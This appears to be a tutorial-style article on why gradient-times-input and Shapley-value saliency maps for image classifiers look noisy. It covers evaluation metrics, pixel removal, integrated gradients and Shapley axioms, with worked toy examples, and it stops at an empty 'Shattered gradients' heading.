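# Why gradient-times-input and Shapley-value saliency maps are noisy, and how mask-based methods responded

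## Saliency maps, intrinsic justification and the meanings of "noisy"

An image classifier is a program, now usually a deep neural network, that takes the numbers making up an image and returns a probability for each label in a fixed list. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Each number is a coordinate of the input. The network computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and predicts the label with the highest logit. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "fox" become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

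A saliency map scores each input coordinate for its part in the output, and people usually view it as a heat map laid over the image. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi et al., 2022) defines a saliency method as an algorithm that takes a network $f$, an input $x$ and a label $a$, and returns one number per coordinate. The map depends on the label, so the same photograph has one map for "cat" and another for "dog", even if the network gives "dog" a low probability. Two early methods are gradient-times-input, which multiplies each coordinate by the derivative of the logit with respect to it, and Shapley values, which average a coordinate's effect over all orders in which coordinates can be added to the image.

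Methods that divide up credit usually work on the logit rather than the probability, because a label's probability also depends on the other labels' logits. In the example above, raising the "dog" logit from 2 to 4 lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.84 to 0.49, although the "cat" logit has not changed. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) adopts the same convention for classifiers with several labels.

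A little of what a viewer calls noise depends on the colour scale used to draw the map. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) report in *SmoothGrad* that a heat map can come out almost entirely black unless one caps the extreme values. They found that capping at the 99th percentile was enough. One must also choose whether to show signed scores or their absolute values.

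### Intrinsic and extrinsic justification

A popular test of saliency maps is the pointing game, in which a person draws a box around the object in the photograph and the map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the box. This test is extrinsic because its standard comes from outside the model. An intrinsic test, as Gupta and colleagues use the term, uses only the trained network and its data, without human judgement or training a new network. For example, one can cover the pixels that a map ranks highest and record what the same network then outputs.

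The two can conflict over the same map. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If the classifier predicts "car" partly because of the road, a map with high scores on the road is correct, but the pointing game penalises it. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a more worrying case, in which a skin-cancer classifier that did well on its benchmark turned out to base its decisions on rulers, which doctors had placed beside lesions they already suspected. Someone auditing that classifier needs a map that highlights the ruler. A test that rewards agreement with a dermatologist would favour a map of the lesion, and so encourage the auditor to trust the classifier for a false reason.

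That is the argument for insisting on intrinsic justification when the aim is to learn what the model does. However, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) argue in *Beyond Faithfulness* that every saliency map is an abstraction that gives up information so that people can read it, and an intrinsic test does not measure whether they can. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own measures. Asking users does not easily solve the problem, because, as Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) point out in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, people tend to overestimate how well they understand a model.

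### Four things people call noise

Complaints that a map is "noisy" cover at least four different faults, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The most visible kind of noise is scatter, where a single map gives high scores to pixels that form no recognisable part of anything. Boggust and colleagues note that maps of the plain gradient sometimes give almost every pixel a nonzero score. Anyone can measure scatter from the map alone, for instance by counting how many pixels it takes to reach half of the total score, but this count doesn't show whether the map is wrong. Smilkov and colleagues leave open whether the scattered pixels are central to the network's decision or the gradient is a poor stand-in for importance.

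The experiments of Carter and colleagues make the former possibility hard to dismiss. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. From each test image they removed pixels one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its predicted label, until 5% of the image remained on a background of zeros. A standard network, ResNet20, classified the full images with 92.52% accuracy and these remnants, about fifty pixels each, with 92.48%. Four people who tried to classify such remnants averaged 19.2%, against roughly 94% for people looking at full images. Carter and colleagues argue that if a network relies on patterns like these, a faithful method should output pixels that look like nonsense.

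The fact that fifty pixels are enough for the prediction does not prove that the network uses those fifty when it has the whole image. A different search procedure found other sufficient sets for CIFAR-10 networks, with more pixels along the edges. The search that found the fifty pixels also used the network's predicted label, so their layout may itself carry information about the label. The result shows that a scattered map can be right, but not whether any particular one is.

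The same method can give a cleaner map on a different network, a further hint that some of the scatter comes from the model. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that gradient maps are unstructured for ordinary networks, but show the structures of the image for networks hardened against adversarial changes (tiny alterations designed to flip the label). Cleaner maps do not guarantee a sensible model, though. Carter and colleagues found that a hardened CIFAR-10 network also confidently classified tiny sets of pixels that mean nothing to a person.

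Instability is a fault in the relation between two maps. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an interpretation fragile if someone can construct a second image that looks the same and gets the same label, yet has a substantially different map. They count two images as looking the same if no coordinate differs by more than a set limit. They compare the maps using rank correlation, which measures how similarly the maps order the pixels, and top-*k* overlap, the percentage of the *k* highest-scoring pixels that the maps share. These tests need only the model and the images, so instability can be judged intrinsically.

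Sampling error appears when a method estimates its scores from random draws. An exact Shapley value requires evaluating every subset of the coordinates, which is infeasible for an image, so software samples some of them. RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, likewise averages the network's outputs over random masks. Two runs with different random seeds give different maps for the same network, image and label. Boggust and colleagues show this for a melanoma classifier with LIME, which fits a simple model to random variations of the input, and they observe that a clinician who sees one run may take it for the answer. Running the method twice can reveal the error. Taking more samples reduces it, but halving it takes four times as many if the draws are independent. Gradient-times-input has no sampling error, because it draws nothing at random.

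The most serious fault is a high score on a pixel that the model does not rely on. It is also the hardest to demonstrate, because nobody knows exactly which pixels a network relies on. Fresz and colleagues address this by arranging four pictures in a square mosaic, two from the class in question and two from other classes. They count any positive score on the other classes' pictures as a false positive. The test needs no annotation beyond the existing class labels, but it assumes that the evidence for a class lies mainly in the pictures with that label. Carter and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. In one photograph of a pizza, they found that pixels on the plate and the table were enough for the model to classify it as "pizza". If a mosaic included a different dish on a round plate, the test would count a correct map's positive scores on that plate as false positives.

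A more direct approach is to interfere with a pixel and see whether the output changes.

### Removing pixels

A network with a fixed number of inputs needs a value for every pixel, so removing a pixel means replacing its value, and the replacement defines what "absent" means. The simplest replacement is a constant, such as black, grey or the average colour of the data. Researchers also blur the region, fill it with plausible content from a generative model, or paste in pixels from another image. Sarpong and Commey count such choices among the assumptions behind attributions, and conclude that no method is free of these assumptions.

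Each fill-in has its own problem. A constant cannot remove a pixel that already has the same colour. Boggust and colleagues give the example of X-rays, where a fracture often appears as a black line and so gets no score when measured against a black reference image. A constant also creates sharp outlines, and Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may label an oval patch of image on a plain canvas "balloon". Blurring avoids hard edges but removes too little when the region is small, since a good classifier can often recover the missing detail from the surroundings.

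A more general difficulty underlies these. An image that is half grey may resemble nothing in the training data, and training did not control the network's output on such images. If the label's probability falls after pixels are removed, the reason may be that those pixels mattered, or only that the image has become unlike the training data. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) both raise this problem.

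Carter and colleagues show how large the effect can be. When they kept a random 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image, a ResNet20 trained on full images scored 9.98%, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes. A ResNet20 trained on images reduced in this way scored 50.25%, so the pixels held enough information to classify half the images correctly, but the original network could not use it. Gupta and colleagues claim that in practice image networks continue to work well on masked inputs. That may be true for masks that keep large connected regions, but these results contradict it for masks that keep only a few scattered pixels.

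One response, proposed by Hooker, Erhan and colleagues in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), is ROAR, or "remove and retrain". It deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on what is left, and treats a large loss of accuracy as a sign that the ranking was good. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) explains that retraining is meant to keep images with missing pixels within the range the network has been prepared for. But the retrained network is not the one whose map is being evaluated. ROAR measures how much information about the label the deleted pixels held for some network of that design, which is why Gupta and colleagues class it as non-intrinsic.

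### Insertion and deletion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues turned pixel removal into two standard measures. The insertion score starts from an image with everything removed, restores the pixels in order of saliency, and averages the probability of the label along the way, so a high value is good. The deletion score starts from the full image and removes pixels in the same order, so a low value is good.

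Take an image of four pixels, A, B, C and D, and a network that gives "cat" these invented probabilities when some pixels are kept and the rest are grey:

| Pixels kept | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| C | 0.14 |
| C, D | 0.20 |
| B | 0.50 |
| A, C, D | 0.60 |
| A, B | 0.80 |
| A, B, D | 0.86 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.90 |

Suppose that a map ranks the pixels B, A, D, C. Restoring them in that order gives 0.50, 0.80, 0.86 and 0.90, and the average, 0.765, is the insertion score. Removing them in that order gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.10, for a deletion score of 0.26. A map with the opposite ranking, C, D, A, B, gets an insertion score of 0.46 and a deletion score of 0.565, which is worse on both counts. (Some versions also count the starting image, which shifts the numbers slightly.)

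Both measures use only a map's ranking of the pixels. A map that gives B nearly all the credit gets the same result as one that spreads credit almost evenly if both rank the pixels in the same order, so neither measure penalises scatter as such.

The two measures also favor different kinds of maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that spread-out maps do better on insertion and sharp ones on deletion. It prefers deletion because the early steps of deletion stay close to the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary and distant one. But Gupta and colleagues tested a map of random numbers on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the large photograph collection ImageNet, and it scored 0.45 on deletion, close to the 0.42 of gradient-times-input and better than two methods built to find important regions. Insertion separated the random map from gradient-times-input more clearly,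 with scores of 0.45 and 0.56.

On the insertion metric, a fixed blob in the centre of the image scored 0.74, even though it was computed without using the image or the network. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to photographers placing objects in the middle. On crops taken from the corners of the images, the blob's score fell to 0.62, but the random map's score fell almost as much, from 0.45 to 0.35, so the drop alone is weak support for their explanation. Whether or not they are right, a high insertion score is evidence that the top-ranked pixels are useful to the network, however the ranking was produced.

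### Where the fault may lie

Gradient-times-input and Shapley values both compute their scores from the model, using rules that their proponents can defend without appealing to what a person expects to see. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless refer to the "noisiness" of the ideas behind both. Principled derivations have also not made attribution methods agree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

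A saliency map may look noisy because the model really does depend on scattered pixels, in which case the map is correct and the training needs attention. The noise may also come from the calculation, if a derivative taken at a single point doesn't represent its surroundings or a Shapley estimate uses too few samples. A better computation would then clean up the map. Finally, the principle itself may be at fault, since dividing an output among thousands of pixels may fail to identify the pixels that matter even when computed perfectly.

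## What gradient-times-input and Shapley values are designed to measure

Gradient-times-input and Shapley values both estimate how much a coordinate adds to the logit, compared with an image where it is absent. One can compute both by hand on a network with two inputs, and they can disagree even when each set of scores adds up to the output.

### The effect of setting a coordinate to zero

Let $f(x)$ be the logit of the chosen label on an image $x$ with coordinates $x_1, \dots, x_n$. We remove coordinate $i$ by setting it to zero, and call the resulting image $x_{i \to 0}$. The exact effect of the removal is $f(x) - f(x_{i \to 0})$. Measuring this effect for every coordinate takes one run of the network per coordinate, or more than 150,000 runs for an ordinary photograph.

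The derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ offers a shortcut. It is the rate at which the logit changes with coordinate $i$ while the others stay fixed. If that rate stayed constant as the coordinate moved down to zero, the logit would fall by the rate times the distance, and the distance is $x_i$:

$$f(x) - f(x_{i \to 0}) \approx x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

The right-hand side is the gradient-times-input score. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the derivatives for all coordinates, so computing the whole map takes little compute.

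Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) show in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the exact effect of setting a coordinate to zero equals $x_i$ times the average derivative as the coordinate moves between zero and its actual value. Gradient-times-input replaces that average with the derivative at the actual value, and the error can be as large as the effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give an example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* of a one-input network that computes $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient-times-input score is zero, although setting $x$ to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

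A plain gradient map measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input, whereas gradient-times-input is designed to measure how much each input contributes to the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as $1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, show that the next dollar would add more to the final capital if it went into the second investment. But if the person has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, gradient-times-input attributes \$105,000 of the final capital to the first and only \$10,000 to the second.

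That breakdown assumes that zero means "absent", which is true for money. For images, it depends on the preprocessing. Many networks receive images with the average colour already subtracted, so a coordinate of zero stands for average brightness rather than black.

### Why the scores add up to the logit

In the investment model, the two scores sum to the prediction of \$115,000. A short proof shows that the scores also sum to the prediction for a large class of neural networks.

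A unit in a typical network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. Suppose that every bias is zero, and multiply all the coordinates of the image by a positive number $t$. Each weighted sum in the first layer is then $t$ times as large. The ReLU preserves the factor, because $\text{ReLU}(tz) = t\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ when $t$ is positive. The second layer therefore receives inputs that are $t$ times as large, and the argument repeats up to the logit. (Pooling layers, which pass on the average or the maximum of a group of values, preserve the factor too.) Hence, for positive $t$,

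$$f(tx) = t f(x)$$

Now differentiate both sides with respect to $t$. By the chain rule, the left side gives the sum of $x_i$ times the derivative of $f$ at $tx$, and the right side gives $f(x)$. Setting $t = 1$ yields

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = f(x)$$

Gupta and Arora (2019) give this proof in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. The proof requires the derivatives to exist at $x$, which can fail only if some unit's weighted sum is exactly zero.

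Under the summation property, the scores add up to the model's output, or to the difference between that output and the output on a baseline image. Other names for the property include "completeness", "summation to delta" and "efficiency". Sundararajan and colleagues regard it as a check that a method has left nothing out, and consider it most useful when people use the model's numerical output and not just its top label, as with a model that sets insurance premiums. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), the property also gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. A score of 0.3 then represents 0.3 units of logit, whereas without the property only the ranking of the scores might be meaningful.

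Most image networks do have biases, and then the proof fails at the first step. It is easy to see what replaces it. For a given image, each ReLU is either on or off. As long as a small change to the image switches none of them, the logit is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) + c$$

The constant $c$ is the total contribution of the biases through the active units. The scores add up to $f(x) - c$, and $c$ varies across images and labels. In the example $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, $c$ is the entire output.

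Gupta and Arora tested how much this matters in VGG-19, a 19-layer network with biases, trained on ImageNet. For one randomly selected image, they plotted the logits against the sums of the corresponding scores and found a roughly linear relationship, which they acknowledge they have no theory to explain. They claim the summation property only up to a scaling factor, so the scores may add up to some multiple of the logit. That is enough to compare the scores one pixel gets for different labels, which was their purpose, but not to read a score as an amount of logit. One image in one network is weak evidence for either use.

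### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Several other methods divide up the logit by passing it backwards through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit as the output's "relevance". It then divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their weighted inputs. If a unit without a bias has a relevance of 8 and receives weighted inputs of 3 and 1, the units that supplied them receive 6 and 2. The ε-LRP variant adds a small number ε to the denominator of these proportions to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. DeepLIFT works similarly, but it first runs the network on a baseline image and then divides up differences from the baseline's values.

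Ancona and colleagues proved that both procedures are versions of gradient-times-input with one ingredient changed. An ordinary gradient is a product of weights and slopes along each path through the network, summed over all paths. The methods differ in what they use as the slope of a nonlinear function $\sigma$ at a unit whose weighted sum is $z$, or $\bar{z}$ on the baseline image $x'$:

| Method | Quantity used as the slope | Multiplier at the input |
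|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | $\sigma'(z)$ | $x_i$ |
| ε-LRP | $\sigma(z)/z$ | $x_i$ |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | $(\sigma(z) - \sigma(\bar{z}))/(z - \bar{z})$ | $x_i - x'_i$ |

For a ReLU, the first two entries are the same, because the slope and the ratio of output to input are both 1 when $z$ is positive and both 0 when $z$ is negative. ε-LRP therefore gives the same scores as gradient-times-input on a network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, as long as ε is negligible. This holds even if the network has biases, but then the sum of the ε-LRP scores also differs from the logit by the constant $c$.

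DeepLIFT needs stronger conditions. If the baseline is all zeros, the network has no biases and $\sigma(0) = 0$, then every unit's value on the baseline image is zero, and the DeepLIFT quantity becomes $\sigma(z)/z$. So on a ReLU network without biases, all three methods produce the same map. Their agreement on such a network is not evidence that the map is correct, because all three are the same calculation.

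The equivalence holds only for the ReLU. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so $\sigma(z)/z$ becomes huge for small $z$. Ancona and colleagues found that with sigmoids, ε-LRP concentrates its scores on a few pixels and no longer produces meaningful maps.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a method that has the summation property with or without biases. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$ and moves in a straight line to the actual image $x$, changing all coordinates together. It averages the derivatives met along the way:

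$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ because of the chain rule. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the logit at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. The derivative of $g$ is the sum over all coordinates of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the partial derivative of $f$ with respect to coordinate $i$ at that point. Integrating this from $\alpha = 0$ to $1$ gives the sum of the scores, which therefore equals $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$. The proof doesn't require $f$ to scale with the image, so it also holds for networks with biases.

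In the example $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line between them and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. This score equals the whole output, whereas gradient-times-input gives 0.

The scores add up to the difference between the input's logit and the baseline's. If the network gives "cat" a logit of 10 on the photograph and 3 on a black image, integrated gradients with a black baseline divides 7 among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the prediction is close to zero, so that one can read the scores as shares of the prediction itself.

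In a ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same result as gradient-times-input. The straight line from the baseline to the image consists of scaled copies of the image. Scaling by a positive number switches no ReLU on or off, so the gradient is the same all along the line.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a group's earnings among its members, called players. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953. For images, the players are the coordinates, and the earnings $v(S)$ of a set $S$ of coordinates are the logit when some fill-in replaces every coordinate outside $S$.

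Imagine adding the coordinates one at a time, in a random order, until the image is whole. When coordinate $i$ arrives, the logit changes by some amount, which depends on the coordinates that are already there. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that amount over all possible orders. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) gives this form alongside the more common one, which groups the orders by the set $S$ of coordinates that came before $i$:

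$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ coordinates, and $|S|$ is the number of coordinates in $S$. The fraction is the share of the $n!$ orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, because there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange those members and $(n - |S| - 1)!$ ways to arrange the coordinates after $i$.

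The summation property follows because the changes in any single order add up to the logit of the full image minus the logit with nothing present, and averaging over orders preserves that total.

The formula looks arbitrary at first, since one could weight the sets in other ways. Its main justification is that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the full image and the image with nothing present.
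- Symmetry: two coordinates that have the same effect whichever others are present get the same score.
- Null player: a coordinate that never changes the output gets zero.
- Additivity: if an output is the sum of two others, each coordinate's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves uniqueness using simple games in which the output is some number $k$ if every coordinate in a group $T$ is present, and zero otherwise. A coordinate outside $T$ never changes the output, so it gets zero. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so they get equal scores. The scores add up to $k$, so each member gets $k$ divided by the size of $T$. These three axioms therefore determine the scores for every such game. Any $v$ that is zero when no coordinates are present is a sum of these games, one for each group, so additivity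 determines the scores for $v$ too.

The proof also shows that the Shapley value divides each joint effect equally among the coordinates that take part in it. A joint effect is a part of the output that appears only when two or more particular coordinates are all present.

### SHAP

The best-known application of these results is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They observed that six existing methods, including LRP and DeepLIFT, all approximate the model by a constant plus one score for each feature that is present. They asked which scores of that form satisfy three conditions. Local accuracy is the summation property. Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature absent from the original input, so it has no effect on a photograph with all its pixels. Consistency requires that if a feature adds at least as much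 in a second model as in the first, whichever other features are present, its score must not be lower in the second.

Lundberg and Lee argued that only Shapley values meet all three, relying on a 1985 theorem by the mathematician H. Peyton Young. That theorem replaces the null-player and additivity axioms with a condition like consistency. It also requires symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee claimed was redundant in their setting.

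Symmetry is not redundant, as van Batenburg (2025) shows in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis, with a counterexample that can be checked by hand. If features are added in one fixed order and each is scored by how much it changes the output, the scores sum to the total change and are consistent. But if a model outputs 0 with neither of two features, 1 with either alone and 3 with both, the first feature gets 1 and the second gets 2, although the model does not distinguish between them. Van Batenburg proves that uniqueness holds if symmetry is also required and both symmetry and consistency are restricted to the features present in the input. Averaging over orders therefore rests on a judgement about equal treatment that does not follow from consistency alone.

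Shapley values are also unique only for a given $v$, which depends on the rule for removing features. SHAP defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the features in $S$, and approximates this expectation in practice. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that different ways of setting up the game give such different scores that citing the uniqueness result is meaningless. For images, the removal rule matters a great deal, and so does the number of subsets, which doubles with each extra coordinate.

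### Why the axioms appeal

Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could think of no empirical test that separated a faulty map from a misbehaving model or from a side effect of altering the images. They turned to axioms because a proof can show whether a method satisfies them. Sarpong and Commey describe the claim that integrated gradients has the summation property as a theorem about the method, not a hypothesis about a dataset.

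The axioms also involve only the output, the coordinates and the scores, so two networks that compute the same function get the same Shapley values even if they are built differently. Gradient-times-input has the same property, because a derivative depends only on the function. LRP and DeepLIFT can lack it. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a serious fault, because two training runs could learn the same function with different weights and so produce different maps.

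Van Batenburg mentions another advantage, which is that people can judge the axioms without understanding the formula. A doctor who would struggle with a weighted sum over subsets can still decide whether an input that never affects the output should score zero.

However, someone has to decide that the axioms describe importance, because they don't come from the model. Few people would object to the null-player axiom, but the case for additivity is less obvious. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) defends additivity for ensembles, where several models vote and it seems natural to combine their scores with the same weights as their votes. That reason doesn't apply to a single network, yet the uniqueness proof above depends on additivity. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues that the four axioms together are often too restrictive for explaining models.

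None of the axioms depends on where a pixel is. They treat the image as a list of coordinates, and would still apply if someone shuffled the pixels and rewired the first layer to match. A map that scatters credit across the whole photograph can satisfy all of them. The null-player axiom rules out credit for a pixel that has no effect, but not for thousands of pixels that each have a slight effect.

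### A network with two inputs

Both methods can satisfy the summation property on the same network and still give different scores. Consider a network without biases that computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

at the input $(2, 1)$, with zero as the baseline. The output is $3 - 1 = 2$.

Near this input both ReLUs are on, so the function simplifies to $(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$. The derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 and 2, and multiplying them by the input gives gradient-times-input scores of $(0, 2)$.

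For the Shapley values one needs the output for each combination of coordinates:

| Coordinates present | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | (2, 0) | 0 |
| $x_2$ only | (0, 1) | 1 |
| both | (2, 1) | 2 |

If $x_1$ is added first, it contributes 0 and $x_2$ then contributes 2. If $x_2$ is added first, it contributes 1 and $x_1$ contributes the other 1. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of $(0.5, 1.5)$. Both methods' attributions sum to the output of 2, but gradient-times-input assigns none of it to $x_1$, while the Shapley values assign $x_1$ a quarter.

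For nonnegative inputs, $f$ equals $x_2 + \min(x_1, x_2)$. At $(2, 1)$, the first term contributes one unit that depends only on $x_2$, and the second contributes a joint unit that requires both coordinates. Because $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, a small change to $x_1$ doesn't affect the output, and gradient-times-input gives all of the joint unit to $x_2$. But the joint unit would disappear if $x_1$ were absent, so the Shapley value splits it equally between the two coordinates.

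Gradient-times-input poorly estimates the effect of removing $x_1$ here. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output from 2 to 1, so the true effect is 1, but the estimate is 0 because the slope with respect to $x_1$ is zero while $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$. The slope jumps to 1 when $x_1$ falls below $x_2$. The estimate for $x_2$ is correct, since removing $x_2$ lowers the output by 2.

Removing $x_1$ alone has an effect of 1 and removing $x_2$ alone has an effect of 2, but removing both has an effect of 2, not 3. The separate effects count the joint unit twice, because it disappears whichever coordinate one removes. No pair of scores can therefore match all three effects. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, for the methods they compare, the scores match the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly, in which case all the methods agree.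 On any other network, each method's scores are wrong for some removals, and which removals these are depends on the method.

It may seem puzzling that the uniqueness theorem allows the disagreement at all. Gradient-times-input satisfies the summation property on this network, it gives zero to a coordinate that the function ignores, and it is additive. The explanation is that Shapley's theorem covers only rules that compute their scores from $v$, which here means from the four outputs in the table. Gradient-times-input uses the slope at $(2, 1)$, which the table does not contain. A second function makes this clear:

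$$h(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \min\left(\tfrac{x_1}{2},\, 2x_2\right)$$

A ReLU network without biases can compute $h$ for non-negative inputs. On the four combinations, $h$ has the same outputs as $f$, so its Shapley values are also $(0.5, 1.5)$. But near $(2, 1)$, $h$ equals $x_2 + x_1/2$, and gradient-times-input gives $(1, 1)$. In Lundberg and Lee's terms, gradient-times-input violates consistency, because each coordinate adds the same amounts in $f$ and $h$ but gets different scores.

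The Shapley values cannot distinguish $f$ from $h$, which is a defect if we want to know how the output responds to small changes at $(2, 1)$, but not if we want to know what happens when coordinates are absent.

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives $(0, 2)$ again, because the network has no biases. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, where integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ and the Shapley values split it equally. They describe integrated gradients as following a straight line from the baseline to the input, and the Shapley values as averaging over routes that change one coordinate at a time, with one route for each order of the coordinates. The scores from every such route add up to the same total, so the total cannot be used to choose between routes. They call a preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective",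 but use integrated gradients themselves, partly because it needs only 20 to 300 gradient computations.

### Three kinds of saliency score

Gupta and colleagues group saliency methods by what their scores mean. In the first group, scores measure the effect of changing one pixel, either by a tiny amount or by setting it to zero, grey or a random value. They include gradient-times-input in this group, along with the plain gradient and occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the change in output. In the second group, which includes LRP and DeepLIFT, scores are amounts of credit passed back from the output through the network under rules that preserve the total. In the third group, scores are averages over many inputs, which Gupta and colleagues describe as attempts to reduce noise. They place Shapley values in this group, along with SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several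 copies of an image with random noise added.

These categories overlap. On a ReLU network, gradient-times-input, which is based on the effect of a small change, gives the same values as ε-LRP, which passes credit back through the layers. Integrated gradients averages gradients over a range of inputs, and its attributions also sum to the change in output from a baseline.

Placing Shapley values beside SmoothGrad is the most debatable choice, since the two average for different reasons. SmoothGrad averages to reduce the noise found in single gradient maps. The Shapley formula, which predates saliency maps by decades, averages over the orders in which coordinates can be added, so that no coordinate gains from being added early or late. The two methods also average over different inputs. When the added noise is modest, SmoothGrad's copies all resemble the original photograph, whereas a Shapley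 average includes images with almost every pixel missing.

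## Noise from gradients that change abruptly between nearby inputs

Gradient-times-input uses the slope of the logit at one image as if it stayed constant down to an input of zero. In a ReLU network, two images that look the same can have quite different slopes, and therefore different maps, even though their logits are nearly equal.

### Linear regions and their borders

As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the logit is a weighted sum of the input coordinates plus a constant. Images that share the same on/off pattern form a linear region, where the gradient is constant. Regions meet at borders where the input to some ReLU is exactly zero. The logit is continuous across a border because the switching unit outputs zero there, but the gradient jumps because the unit's weights contribute to it only when the unit is on.

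The two-input function from the previous section, $f = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, has such a border along the line $x_1 = x_2$. When $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$, the second ReLU is off and the gradient is $(1, 1)$. When $x_1$ is larger, both are on and the gradient is $(0, 2)$. Moving $x_1$ from 0.9 to 1.1 crosses the border:

| | At (0.9, 1) | At (1.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.9 | 2.0 |
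| Gradient-times-input | (0.9, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Shapley values | (0.45, 1.45) | (0.5, 1.5) |

The output rises by 0.1, while the first coordinate's gradient-times-input score falls from nearly half of the total to zero. The Shapley values change by only 0.05 each. With a fixed fill-in, they can't jump at a border because they are averages of differences between outputs, and outputs change continuously.

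Checking that the scores add up to the output does not reveal the problem, because both pairs of gradient-times-input scores pass. In a network without biases, this check can never reveal it, because the scores add up to the logit on both sides of a border and the logit is the same on both sides. If some coordinates lose credit at the border, the others gain the same amount.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with a network's depth, and the number of places where the gradient jumps grows with it. The size of the jumps matters too. Smilkov and colleagues examined one case in a trained network by moving from a photograph to a slightly noisier copy that looked identical. Along the way, they plotted the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel as fractions of the largest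 derivative in the whole image. The derivatives changed considerably, even though the network classified every image on the path correctly. This example covers only one pixel of one photograph, but it shows that the effect in the table can occur in trained networks as well as toy functions.

### Shattered gradients

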